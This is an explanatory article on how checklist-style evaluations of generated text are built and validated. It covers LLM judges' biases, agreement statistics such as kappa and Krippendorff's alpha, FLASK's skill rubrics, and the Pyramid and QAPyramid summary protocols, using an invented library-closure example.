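# Checklist-style evaluation of generated text: how the questions are built and validated

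## What it means to score a text against a checklist

Checklist-style evaluation is a way of judging generated text, such as a summary or a chatbot's answer, by asking many narrow questions about it. Each question is an *item*, usually answered yes or no, and the set of items is a *checklist*. A *judge*, either a person or a language model, answers the items, and the evaluator combines the answers into one or more scores. The main alternative is an *overall score*, a single mark for the whole text, often from 1 to 5. Researchers use both kinds of score to compare, and sometimes to train, the systems that write the texts.

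An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose a town council publishes this notice:

> Eastbrook council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library for repairs from 3 March until September. A mobile library will stop in the market square every Thursday. Residents may keep borrowed books until the branch reopens.

A resident asks a language model for a two-sentence summary that includes where to borrow books during the closure. The model produces this:

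> Eastbrook's council has voted to close the Mill Street library for repairs from 3 March until November. Residents can keep any books they have borrowed until it reopens.

A reader giving a single mark might well settle on 4 out of 5, since the summary is fluent, short and on topic. Now take six items:

1. Is the summary grammatical? Yes.
2. Is it two sentences long? Yes.
3. Is the closing date right? Yes.
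4. Is the reopening date right? No.
5. Does it mention that residents may keep borrowed books? Yes.
6. Does it include where to borrow books during the closure? No.

Four yes answers out of six give a *pass rate* of 67%, but the two failures matter more than that number. The summary gets the reopening date wrong by two months and omits the one thing the resident specifically asked for. A mark of 4 identifies neither failure. The percentage alone wouldn't either, because an accurate summary with poor grammar and a third sentence would also score 67%. A checklist also catches only the errors its questions cover, so without item 4 this one would have missed the wrong date.

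*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring criteria for language models, distinguishes three kinds of criteria. Holistic criteria yield one overall judgement. Analytic criteria, the middle form, yield a separate mark for each *dimension* (a named quality such as fluency). Atomic criteria reduce each requirement to a single yes/no proposition. The word *rubric* covers written criteria of all these kinds, so a "rubric" may be a description of what a score of 3 means in one paper and a list of forty questions in another.

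### Why evaluators moved to items

For years, evaluators mostly scored generated text by counting the words it shared with a *reference*, a model answer usually written by a person. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words or short word sequences reappear in the new text. In the library example, if the reference's first sentence differs from the generated one only in having "September", 16 of the 17 generated words match. The error therefore barely lowers the score, while a correct paraphrase would score far worse.

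Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, measured how often ROUGE and human judges ranked summarisation systems in the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, pairs of systems less than half a ROUGE point apart scored 0.08 on one dataset and 0.0 on another. Half a point is about the improvement that a typical paper reported. Few pairs were that close, so the estimates are rough, but they don't support choosing between similar systems by ROUGE. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, also found the classical automatic measures unreliable for dialogue when they compared them with human ratings.

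Human marks are the obvious replacement, and for a long time raters gave them on rating scales. In *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) counted 22 papers that used such scales and only 3 that used yes/no questions in the part of their sample up to 2023. They note that raters often don't explain their marks, and that a mark doesn't show which passage is at fault.

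Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested what an overall mark reflects. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no to each. The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall mark. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the request contained lowered it much less, so a system could make many of them and still get good marks.

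In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models write in either a more assertive or a less assertive tone, then compared crowdworkers' yes/no answers with the researchers' own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the text sounded confident. Asking separately about facts stops raters from ignoring them in favour of style, but doesn't ensure that raters check them.

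Vague criteria also make annotators disagree. For *How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of step-by-step instructions, annotators decided whether a procedure contained a "critical failure". In the pilots, some flagged every departure from the reference, while others overlooked plain mistakes in smooth prose, and their agreement was 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha (defined below; 1 is perfect). Agreement rose to 0.593 after the researchers added examples and improved the training, but they also screened the final annotators with a test, so the increase cannot be attributed to clearer criteria alone. Agreement also depended on the form of the question. Alpha fell to 0.307 when the same annotators had to agree on *where* the first failure occurred, not just whether there was one. Subasic and colleagues found something similar in their pilots. Annotators could tell whether a reply was a reasonable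 continuation of a conversation but struggled to rank reasonable replies, so the final study asked for a yes or a no.

*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison between rating a whole text and checking it item by item. It collected two sets of human judgements on the faithfulness of 120 long summaries, meaning whether their sources supported what they said. In one set, annotators rated each summary as a whole. In the other, they gave a yes or no to each clause, and the summary's score was the average. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between annotators was 14.0 points for whole-summary ratings and 7.8 for clause-level checks. Some of that drop is probably arithmetic, since an average of many small judgements varies less than one large judgement. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order, which suggests that clause-level checks mainly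 improved precision here.

### Language models as judges

Each checklist item needs its own answer, and human answers are slow and expensive to collect. Many evaluators therefore give the text and the criteria to a language model to judge. These judges are known to favour longer texts, whichever text comes first, and text from their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured all three biases by having twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, choose between pairs of answers that people had already compared. The judges picked the longer answer 64.9% of the time, against 60.2% for people, though longer answers may also differ in content. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the judges still chose whichever came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%; for the strongest judges, the net preference was close to zero.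 In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5 to 11 percentage points.

Scoring one text at a time against yes/no items removes the ordering problem, because there is no second text, but judges can still favor their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with items that a computer program could settle, such as whether a piece of code passes a given test. On the coding items, most judges wrongly passed their own failures more often than those of unrelated models. On simpler items about following instructions, the tendency was weaker, and statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges. On these simpler items, the bias was about as large with yes/no scoring as with direct numerical scoring, and much smaller than when judges compared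 two texts. Self-preference need not change a ranking. When *How2Everything* rescored the same outputs with judges from three model families, the scores changed but the order of the systems stayed the same.

How far to trust a model judge therefore depends on the task. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets and found everything from close agreement to none. The paper recommends checking a judge against human answers on the task at hand before relying on it, which is still good advice even though the models it tested are now old.

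### Where the criteria come from

An evaluator can draw checklist items from four places, and the choice determines which faults the checklist can find. FLASK, which scores answers on twelve skills, starts from a fixed list of qualities. QAPyramid turns a reference summary into questions. FineSurE checks a summary's sentences against the *source*, the document being summarized. Other methods take their items from the user's instruction.

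| Origin of the criteria | Item from the library example | What such items tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of qualities | Is the summary grammatical? | Requirements peculiar to one task |
| A reference | Does it mention that residents may keep borrowed books? | False additions, and good content that the reference lacks |
| A source document | Is the reopening date right? | Omissions, if the items start from the summary's own sentences |
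| The instruction | Does it include where to borrow books? | Expectations that the user never wrote down |

The library checklist mixes all four, and practical checklists often do the same.

### How to read the agreement figures

A checklist score is useful only if it agrees with some other standard, usually human judgement. Researchers report this agreement with a few statistics, and the right one depends on whether they are comparing scores or yes/no answers.

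For scores the usual tool is correlation, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1. *Pearson correlation* measures how close the paired scores come to lying on a straight line. *Spearman correlation* replaces the scores with ranks first, so that only the order counts. *Kendall correlation*, or tau, also concerns order, but works by counting pairs: the pairs that both scorers put in the same order, minus the pairs they put in opposite orders, divided by all pairs. (A common variant adjusts for ties.)

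Suppose people give four systems average marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a checklist gives them pass rates of 50%, 55%, 60% and 95%. The order is identical, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1, but Pearson is 0.89 because the pass rate rises much more between the last two systems than between the others. Swapping the two middle pass rates puts one of the six pairs of systems in the wrong order, which lowers Kendall to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Spearman to 0.8. Kendall and Spearman values are therefore not interchangeable. None of the three coefficients changes if a judge gives every text one mark too many, so they can't detect that error.

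For yes/no answers the simplest figure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It flatters judges when one answer is much more common than the other. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges both say yes on 85 of 100 items, both say no on 5, and each alone says yes on 5 of the remaining 10, their raw agreement is 90%. Each judge says yes 90% of the time. Two judges answering at random at that rate would both say yes on 81% of items and both say no on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. The actual agreement is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of about 0.44. If yes and no had been equally common, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

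In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three model judges often agreed in one category, but their kappa there was low because one answer made up nearly all the responses. The paper cites a kappa of 0.60 as a common threshold for strong agreement, and its judges averaged 0.118.

*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Large annotation projects favour it because it can handle more than two judges, missing answers and graded scales. For the two judges above, alpha is about 0.45.

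Kappa and alpha treat both judges as equals. When one set of answers counts as the truth, *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using balanced accuracy instead. This is the average of the share of true yes items and the share of true no items that the judge gets right. If the second judge's answers in the example are the truth, the first judge gets 85 of 90 yes items right (94%) and 5 of 10 no items right (50%), for a balanced accuracy of 72%. A judge who said yes to everything would have 90% raw accuracy but a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than random guessing.

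Collot and colleagues base their argument on how turning the judge's answers into pass rates shrinks the true difference between two systems. The difference is multiplied by the sum of the judge's two accuracy rates minus 1, which is 0.44 here, so systems whose true pass rates differ by 10 points would appear about 4.4 points apart. This assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both systems, which isn't true when it favors its own output.

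Agreement can be measured at three levels. *Item-level agreement* concerns single answers and calls for kappa, alpha or balanced accuracy. *Text-level agreement* concerns the scores of single texts, and *system-level agreement* concerns the ranking of the systems that wrote them, based on each system's average score over many texts. Both call for correlation. High agreement at one level does not guarantee high agreement at another. Random mistakes on single items tend to cancel out in a system's average, so a careless judge can still rank systems well. But a small, consistent bias toward one system remains in the average and can put the wrong system first even when most single answers are right.

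System-level correlations also depend heavily on which systems are compared. Deutsch and colleagues found Kendall correlations between ROUGE and human judgement of 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs of systems in their two datasets, but near-zero correlations for close pairs. The higher figures came mostly from pairs so far apart in quality that almost any measure would have ordered them correctly.

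## Choosing the qualities to score: the twelve skills of FLASK

An evaluator who wants more than one score must choose which qualities to score before writing any questions. For summaries the choice is fairly easy, since nearly every summary should be accurate, complete and short. But a general-purpose chatbot receives requests for poems, proofs and medical advice, and no short list of qualities suits them all. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed list of twelve qualities, called skills, and has a language model pick the three that matter most for each request.

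| Ability | Skill | What the judge considers |
|---|---|---|
| Logical thinking | Logical robustness | Does the reasoning hold in general, without contradictions or missed edge cases? |
| | Logical correctness | Is the final answer right, where there is one right answer? |
| | Logical efficiency | Is the reasoning free of redundant steps? |
| Background knowledge | Factuality | Is the background knowledge accurate and backed by evidence? |
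| | Commonsense understanding | Does the response reflect how the everyday world works? |
| Problem handling | Comprehension | Does it meet the stated and implied requirements of the instruction? |
| | Insightfulness | Is it original? |
| | Completeness | Does it cover enough ground in enough detail? |
| | Metacognition | Does it admit uncertainty and the model's own limits? |
| User alignment | Readability | Is it clear and well organised? |
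| | Conciseness | Is it free of unnecessary information? |
| | Harmlessness | Does it avoid bias and risks to safety? |

Ye and colleagues adapted FLASK's twelve skills from an existing classification of question-answering and reading-comprehension tasks. Each skill gets its own score from 1 to 5, so FLASK falls between a single overall score and a checklist of yes/no items.

Any fixed list of skills leaves some errors uncovered. In the library example, the missing mobile library clearly falls under comprehension, but the wrong reopening date is harder to place. A judge would probably lower the factuality mark, but FLASK defines factuality in terms of background knowledge, and none of the twelve skills covers whether a response agrees with a document the user supplied.

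### Labelling the instructions

The test set contains 1,740 instances from 122 existing datasets. Each instance pairs an instruction with a reference answer. An appendix gives 1,700 instances from 120 datasets, and the counts by difficulty also add up to 1,700. Over 40% of the instances come from four collections of general instructions for chatbots. Most of the other datasets, which cover tasks such as school mathematics and haiku writing, supply fewer than ten instances each. Where a dataset had no reference answer, the researchers used one written by the judge model, normally GPT-4.

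GPT-4 also labelled each instance with three skills, one of ten subject domains and a difficulty level from 1 (simple everyday knowledge) to 5 (expert knowledge). The researchers set the limit of three skills by trial and error. Without it, GPT-4 assigned readability and comprehension to most instances, even logic problems, where prose quality hardly matters. The order in which the skills appeared also influenced its choice, so the researchers shuffled them each time.

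Human labellers then checked the labels on 200 instances. They accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels, and their difficulty ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.774 with GPT-4's. The labellers agreed only moderately with one another on difficulty, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.540.

The 95.22% does not show how often GPT-4 missed a relevant skill. Labellers saw the skills that GPT-4 had picked and could reject any that seemed irrelevant, but they did not pick three skills themselves. Missing a skill is a more serious mistake than including a needless one, because FLASK ignores any fault that falls outside the chosen three.

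### What a mark means

For each instance, the judge receives the instruction, the reference answer, the response and a rubric for each chosen skill. It writes comments before giving the scores, which the researchers then average by skill, domain and difficulty. For logical correctness, a response scores 5 if its final answer is completely accurate, 3 if the answer has inaccuracies that would take considerable effort to fix, and 1 if the answer is completely wrong.

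Some rubrics contain value judgements that the skill's name doesn't reveal. On metacognition, a model that attempts an uncertain question while admitting its uncertainty gets a 4, and one that declines to answer and explains why gets a 5. On harmlessness, a response free of bias earns a 5 only if it also explicitly states the risks of the instruction. A 5 for completeness requires as much detail as possible and several examples, which is hard to combine with a 5 for conciseness. Someone who disagrees with these choices can still use FLASK's method, but should rewrite the rubrics first.

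### From skill rubrics to subquestions

A general rubric is hardest to apply when the judge barely understands the task. For FLASK-Hard, a set of 89 expert-level instances, Ye and colleagues therefore replaced the skill rubrics with questions specific to each instance. (They also report a count of 170 expert-level instances and do not explain the difference.) The tasks include finding a checkmate in one move and proving university-level theorems. GPT-4 drafted up to five subquestions per instance, each tied to one of the chosen skills, and the researchers deleted duplicate and irrelevant ones by hand. The judge then scored the response from 1 to 5 on each subquestion.

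The paper's example of completeness, though far easier than anything in FLASK-Hard, shows how subquestions change the scoring. The instruction is to explain how photosynthesis works, and a complete response should cover the roles of sunlight, water and carbon dioxide in producing glucose and oxygen. Suppose a response describes sunlight and water at length, with several examples, but never mentions carbon dioxide. Under the general rubric, a judge could defend a 4, the score for detailed explanations with room for improvement. But if one subquestion is "Does the response explain the role of carbon dioxide?", the response fails it totally and scores a 1 on it. A careful judge using the general rubric might also notice the omission by comparing the response with the reference answer, but the subquestion makes the check explicit.

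Models generally scored lower on FLASK-Hard with subquestions than with skill rubrics. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the subquestions' stricter, more specific requirements. The scale probably contributed too, because on subquestions a response as good as the reference gets a 4 and only a better one gets a 5. The skill rubrics don't have this condition, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

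### Comparison with human scores

To validate the skill scores, Ye and colleagues had ten students at KAIST, the Korean university where FLASK originated, score responses to 200 randomly chosen instances. Three students scored each instance, using the same skill rubrics as the model judge. The responses came from GPT-3.5, Bard, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-13B, with the models' names hidden. Ye and colleagues then compared the students' scores with the judge's score for each skill, and with a single overall score it gave when prompted to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The prompts for both kinds of model score included the reference answer.

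| Judge | Spearman, overall score | Spearman, skill scores | Pearson, overall score | Pearson, skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.680 | 0.673 | 0.732 |
| Claude | 0.352 | 0.432 | 0.391 | 0.458 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.360 | 0.424 | 0.450 | 0.449 |

Skill scores did better in every comparison except the Pearson correlation with GPT-3.5 as judge. All of these figures were higher than the Spearman correlation of 0.333 for ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure.

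With GPT-4 as judge, skill scoring raised the Spearman correlation by 0.039. Removing the reference answer lowered it by 0.164, to 0.516, well below the result for an overall score with a reference. Asking GPT-4 for scores without written comments lowered it to 0.634. An evaluator with limited time would therefore do better to find good reference answers than to refine a list of skills, at least with judges of that generation. A stronger judge may depend less on references, but FLASK's figures don't show whether this is so.

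The design of the comparison also favoured skill scores. The human labellers marked each skill separately, so the researchers had to copy each overall score to every skill to calculate a correlation. Suppose people give a response 2 for logical correctness and 5 for readability. A judge that marks each skill can match both, but an overall score of 3, copied twice, matches neither. Skill scores predicted human skill scores better than an overall score did, which is nearly inevitable if the judge is any good. This doesn't show that they better predict how much people like the response as a whole.

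The skill rubrics also described every mark from 1 to 5, whereas the overall prompt named only the ends of the scale. Some of the gain may come from those descriptions rather than from splitting the score.

Agreement varied far more between skills than between methods. The table below shows the agreement among the human labellers and the correlation between their marks and GPT-4's. The last column shows the correlation, across twelve models, between a model's average response length and its average mark from GPT-4, which is relevant to the verbosity test below.

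| Skill | People with each other (alpha) | GPT-4 with people (Pearson) | Marks with length (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical correctness | 0.730 | 0.896 | 0.147 |
| Metacognition | 0.581 | 0.827 | 0.412 |
| Logical robustness | 0.569 | 0.780 | 0.239 |
| Commonsense understanding | 0.562 | 0.816 | 0.380 |
| Harmlessness | 0.552 | 0.755 | 0.540 |
| Logical efficiency | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.148 |
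| Completeness | 0.467 | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| Factuality | 0.424 | 0.747 | 0.395 |
| Insightfulness | 0.363 | 0.587 | 0.763 |
| Comprehension | 0.296 | 0.575 | 0.478 |
| Conciseness | 0.296 | 0.507 | −0.725 |
| Readability | 0.089 | 0.223 | 0.468 |

Over all skills, the labellers' alpha was 0.488. They had almost no agreement on readability, partly because the marks fell in a narrow range. GPT-4 gave most models an average above 4.5 for readability, and such uniform marks tend to lower alpha. But harmlessness marks were just as high, and the labellers' alpha for that skill was 0.552, so they also seem to have had different ideas of what makes a response readable. A model judge can hardly match people closely when they disagree with each other, so a FLASK readability score deserves much less weight than a score for logical correctness.

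GPT-4 was more consistent than the labellers, with an alpha of 0.835 across three runs of the same prompt, but this measures only its agreement with itself. When GPT-3.5, Claude and GPT-4 each scored the responses, the alpha between them was 0.471, about the same as between the human labellers.

### The verbosity test

Ye and colleagues also argue that finer criteria reduce model judges' bias towards longer texts. They took GPT-3.5's responses to the FLASK-Hard instructions and asked GPT-3.5 to make them wordier without changing the content. They then compared the judge's scores for the two versions. The overall score changed most often, skill scores less often, and scores on subquestions least often.

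This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The researchers left completeness and conciseness out of the two FLASK methods, reasoning that these skills should depend on length. That is reasonable, but they couldn't remove the same considerations from the overall score, because its prompt explicitly asks the judge to weigh depth and level of detail. Length could therefore affect the overall score in ways that it couldn't affect the skill scores. The test also measures stability rather than accuracy, so a judge that gave every response a 3 would pass it perfectly.

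In the table above, length and score are almost unrelated for logical correctness, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that scoring skills separately limits length bias. Yet insightfulness has the highest correlation with length, at 0.763, though nothing in its definition calls for a long response. With only twelve models, some of this may reflect better models writing more. The paper doesn't report the correlation between length and overall score, so we can't tell whether splitting the score reduced the bias.

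### What the skill profile revealed in 2023

FLASK's separate scores revealed differences that a single score would have obscured, though the models it compared are long obsolete. Vicuna-13B, an open model trained on GPT-3.5's responses, nearly matched GPT-3.5 on readability (4.65 against 4.86) but fell far behind on logical correctness (2.57 against 3.77). It had learned to imitate the larger model's style much better than its reasoning.

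The profile depended on the judge, however. When Claude replaced GPT-4 as judge, the gap in logical thinking between open and commercial models shrank considerably. The human marks showed a large gap, so GPT-4's scores were closer to them on this point.

### Later work on skill-level scoring

*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with FLASK, replaced the fixed list of skills with a separate criterion for each of its 765 instances. Each criterion comes with a description of every mark from 1 to 5. For one mathematics problem, the criterion is whether the solution repeatedly substitutes variables to reduce the number 560. The researchers wrote about half the instances by hand, had GPT-4 draft the rest from those examples, and checked one another's work.

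Kim and colleagues then had two model judges score responses using general criteria such as helpfulness, FLASK's skills, and criteria written for each instance. Scores based on the instance-specific criteria agreed best with human marks. Those based on FLASK's skills agreed less well than those based on the general criteria, which contradicts the original finding. Kim and colleagues suggest that the order of construction matters. FLASK started with skills and matched them to existing instructions, whereas BiGGen Bench started with instances and wrote a criterion for each one.

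A simpler explanation is that people in both studies scored by the criteria the researchers favoured, so those criteria agreed best with the human scores. BiGGen Bench's human graders used the same instance-specific rubrics as the model judges, as *SPRI* (2025) notes, and FLASK's labellers used FLASK's skill rubrics. Neither study had people judge the responses by their own standards, so neither can show which criteria best capture what readers value. *RubricRAG* (2026) still cites FLASK as evidence that fine-grained skill scores agree better with people than coarse scores do, but that claim should now be reported alongside the contrary result.

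BiGGen Bench also measured how much the choice of judge affects agreement with people. Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, had an average Pearson correlation of 0.471 with human scores. Further training on GPT-4's feedback raised this to 0.577, and combining three runs raised it to 0.607, close to the 0.623 of GPT-4 Turbo, the best single judge in the study. Response length had almost no correlation with score (0.05 over 78,795 of GPT-4 Turbo's judgements). Kim and colleagues credit this to the detailed rubrics and to scoring one response at a time, but they did not run the same test with general criteria.

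Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLM-Rubric* whether separate scores can predict an overall human judgement, a question FLASK's comparison left open. They asked a language model nine questions about conversations with an information-seeking assistant, on qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality. The raw answers often agreed poorly with people, and became useful only after a small neural network, trained on human ratings, learned how to combine them and how each human judge's standards differed. The network's predictions of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a typical error of less than 0.5, about half that of the uncalibrated baseline.

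It is also unclear how much judges rely on the text of a rubric. *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (2025) trained a small Llama model to grade student essays on separate subskills, with and without the rubric text. The rubric made little difference, and the paper concluded that the model relied mostly on the essay and the name of the subskill. A model trained on graded essays can learn the standard from the grades, so this may not apply to a judge without such training. Still, the result suggests testing whether a carefully worded description changes any marks.

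Another problem is that FLASK scores three skills in a single prompt. The prompt tells the judge to score each skill independently, but *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that judges fail to do so. On FLASK's instances, the open model Qwen3-32B gave a skill the same score alone as alongside the others only 70.1% of the time. All three scores matched in just 41% of cases. Random variation is an unlikely cause, because judges in the study gave the same result at least 98% of the time when they repeated an identical task.

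The researchers then trained the judge to reason about each skill in a joint prompt as it would if the prompt contained only that skill. Agreement rose to 83.6%, and all three marks matched in 59% of cases. The higher agreement does not show that either method is right, because the study compared the judges with GPT-4.1 and not with people. A FLASK score still depends partly on which other skills appear in the prompt, so an evaluator who adds or drops a skill may change the marks for the rest.

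## Turning a reference summary into questions: from the Pyramid method to QAPyramid

Under FLASK's completeness skill, a judge decides whether a response covers enough ground, with little guidance on what counts as enough. A reference summary makes this decision more concrete, because an evaluator can divide it into *content units*, small pieces of information, and check how many of them another summary contains. Dividing the reference is hard because the score depends on the size of the units, and for about twenty years the main protocols had no firm rule for how large they should be.

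### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, wanted to replace the procedure used by the Document Understanding Conference, a series of evaluation campaigns for summarisation systems. Judges compared each summary with one reference and estimated, in steps of 20%, how much of the meaning of each clause in the reference the summary expressed. People who repeated the task agreed with their own earlier estimates only 82% of the time. The scores were also erratic, with some human-written summaries getting as little as 0.1 and some machine-written ones getting 0.5.

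Good summaries of the same documents differ, so annotators using the Pyramid method compare several references and weight each unit of information by how many of them contain it. In one set, all four references mentioned the official accusation against two Libyans over the Lockerbie bombing, and three dated the indictment to 1991. The accusation therefore had a weight of 4 and the date a weight of 3. Sorting the units by weight gives a pyramid, with the few that every reference contains at the top. *The Pyramid Method*, a later journal article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, calls these weights empirical because they come from what people chose to write, not from anyone's opinion of what matters.

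The score compares a summary with the best possible summary of the same size:

score = total weight of the summary's units / highest total weight possible with that number of units

Suppose a pyramid has two units of weight 4, three of weight 3 and many lighter ones. A summary contains units of weight 4, 3 and 2, plus one that no reference mentions, which counts as 0, for a total of 9. The best four units would total 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, so the summary scores 9/14, or 0.64. A summary with a single weight-4 unit would score a perfect 1, so this formula rewards choosing important content more than covering all of it.

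The two researchers independently divided one set of four summaries into units, and their units agreed with an alpha of 0.81. Using one researcher's units instead of the other's changed the summaries' scores by at most 0.08. However, both were inventors of the method, and they describe building a pyramid as laborious.

Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many references a pyramid needs. They gathered ten human-written summaries for each of three document sets, used the scores from nine references as the standard, and then tried fewer references. With one reference, the ranking of five summaries had an average Spearman correlation of 0.41 with the standard, and 8% of the pairs that clearly differed were in the wrong order. With four references, the correlation was 0.87 and almost none of those pairs were reversed. They therefore recommended four or five references. Automatic systems may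 differ from each other more than these human writers did, in which case fewer references might be enough to rank them.

### Dividing a single reference

Nenkova and Passonneau said that a unit should be no bigger than a clause, but deliberately gave no further definition. Annotators decided where one unit ended and the next began mainly by comparing the references. The year 1991 became a separate unit because one reference left it out. If all four had included it, annotators would have had little reason to separate it from the accusation. With only one reference, annotators have nothing to compare, so they lose both the weights and their main guide to unit boundaries.

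Many later studies had only one reference for each text. CNN/DailyMail, a standard news collection, pairs each article with one short summary. For collections like this, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) proposed *atomic content units* in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*. These units were meant to be smaller than the brief sentences earlier researchers had used. Liu and colleagues define an atomic fact as one that needs no further splitting to make human evaluation unambiguous, though they admit in a footnote that a practical definition may be impossible.

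Liu and colleagues wrote all the units themselves. For each sentence in a reference summary, they wrote one unit stating the core of the main clause and another for each additional fact, repeating only as much of the main clause as that fact needed. Crowdworkers then decided whether each unit was present in a system's summary. A summary's score is the share of units present in it, and every unit counts equally.

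The workers agreed well, with an alpha of 0.75, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 when workers from the same pool rated whole summaries from 1 to 5. But the 0.75 measures agreement about whether a unit is present, not whether two people would divide a reference into the same units. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this division remains subjective, but argue that it shouldn't bias comparisons because every system is scored on the same units.

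That argument fails for a single text. Suppose a reference mentions that the Mill Street library will close from 3 March until September, and that a mobile library will visit the market square on Thursdays. One annotator splits the closure into three units (the closure, its start and its end) and treats the mobile library as one. Another treats the closure as one unit and splits the mobile library into three (the service, the place and the day). A summary that covers only the closure scores 75% with the first set of units and 25% with the second, and a summary that covers only the mobile library scores the reverse. These differences may well cancel out over hundreds of texts, but they can decide which summary scores higher on a single text.

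People also have trouble judging whether a unit is good. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to rate units produced by people, a language model and two kinds of automatic parser. The annotators rated the human and model units similarly high and the parsers' units lower. Yet the human units worked substantially better than the model's for scoring individual summaries of shorter texts. The researchers concluded that human units have some useful quality that their rating scheme missed.

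### Questions that identify roles

Grammar provided a more precise definition. Most sentences describe an event or state and the people and things involved in it. Linguists call the verb a *predicate*, and the phrases for who acted, on what, when and where are its *arguments*. *Semantic role labelling* is the task of identifying each verb's arguments and their roles. In "The council closed the library in March", the predicate is "closed", and its arguments are "the council" (who acted), "the library" (what it acted on) and "in March" (when).

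Traditional schemes give these roles technical labels, which annotators have to learn. PropBank, the most widely used, has an 89-page annotation guide. He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer (2015), in *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling*, replaced the labels with everyday questions, and their instructions take up five pages. In their scheme, QA-SRL, the question contains the verb and its wording identifies the role, while the answer is a phrase from the sentence. For the sentence "Eastbrook council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street library for repairs", an annotator might write these pairs:

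| Verb | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| voted | Who voted to do something? | Eastbrook council |
| voted | When did someone vote to do something? | on Tuesday |
| voted | What did someone vote to do? | close the Mill Street library for repairs |
| close | Who might close something? | Eastbrook council |
| close | What might someone close? | the Mill Street library |
| close | Why might someone close something? | for repairs |

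Annotators build each question from a template with seven slots: a question word, an auxiliary verb, a subject, the main verb, an object, a preposition and a second object. Only the question word and the main verb are required. Words such as "someone" and "something" fill the subject and object slots, so each question reveals as little as possible about the other arguments.

He and colleagues hired ten part-time annotators without requiring linguistic training and gave them a short tutorial and about ten example sentences. On newswire text that experts had already labelled for PropBank, the annotators' question-answer pairs captured 86.3% of the experts' relations, including 89.8% for core roles such as who did what, but only 63.6% for circumstances such as time, place and manner. Annotators sometimes skipped adverbs, and they also added relations that PropBank doesn't cover. For example,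 one sentence said that a clarinettist was going to play his mother's favourite tune because it was her birthday, and annotators inferred when he would play it.

In *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*, FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues (2018) later crowdsourced over 250,000 question-answer pairs for more than 64,000 sentences and trained a model to produce such pairs automatically.

QA-SRL defines a unit of a single reference as one verb with one of its arguments. Earlier protocols lacked such a definition. The amount of information in a unit still varies, because an answer can be a single word or a whole clause. In the table, the answer "close the Mill Street library for repairs" contains most of the information in the answers to the three questions about "close".

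### The QAPyramid protocol

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *QAPyramid*, applied this definition to 500 references from CNN/DailyMail, the same ones that Liu and colleagues had divided into atomic units. The protocol has four steps:

1. Software finds the verbs in each reference, 7.6 on average.
2. For each verb, one crowdworker writes up to five questions, with up to three answers each. The workers phrase the questions freely, because the QA-SRL template sometimes produces unnatural ones.
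3. Two other workers check each question and, if they consider it valid, answer it. A pair stays only if both accept it, and a verb with fewer than two surviving pairs goes through the process again.
4. Three workers read a system's summary and decide whether each pair is present, which includes anything that the summary implies. The majority decides. The workers also see the reference, so that they know what a word such as "it" refers to.

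The first three steps produced 8,652 pairs, or about 17 pairs per reference compared with 11 atomic units. For the fourth step, Zhang and colleagues could afford to use only 50 of the references. They tested ten systems: five older models that other researchers had trained on CNN/DailyMail, and five general language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. This gave 8,910 presence judgements.

The QAPyramid workers who judged presence had an alpha of 0.74, compared with 0.75 for atomic units and 0.73 and 0.66 for two other protocols. Smaller units therefore made little difference to how well people agreed on what a summary contains, so QAPyramid's advantage must come from how it divides the reference.

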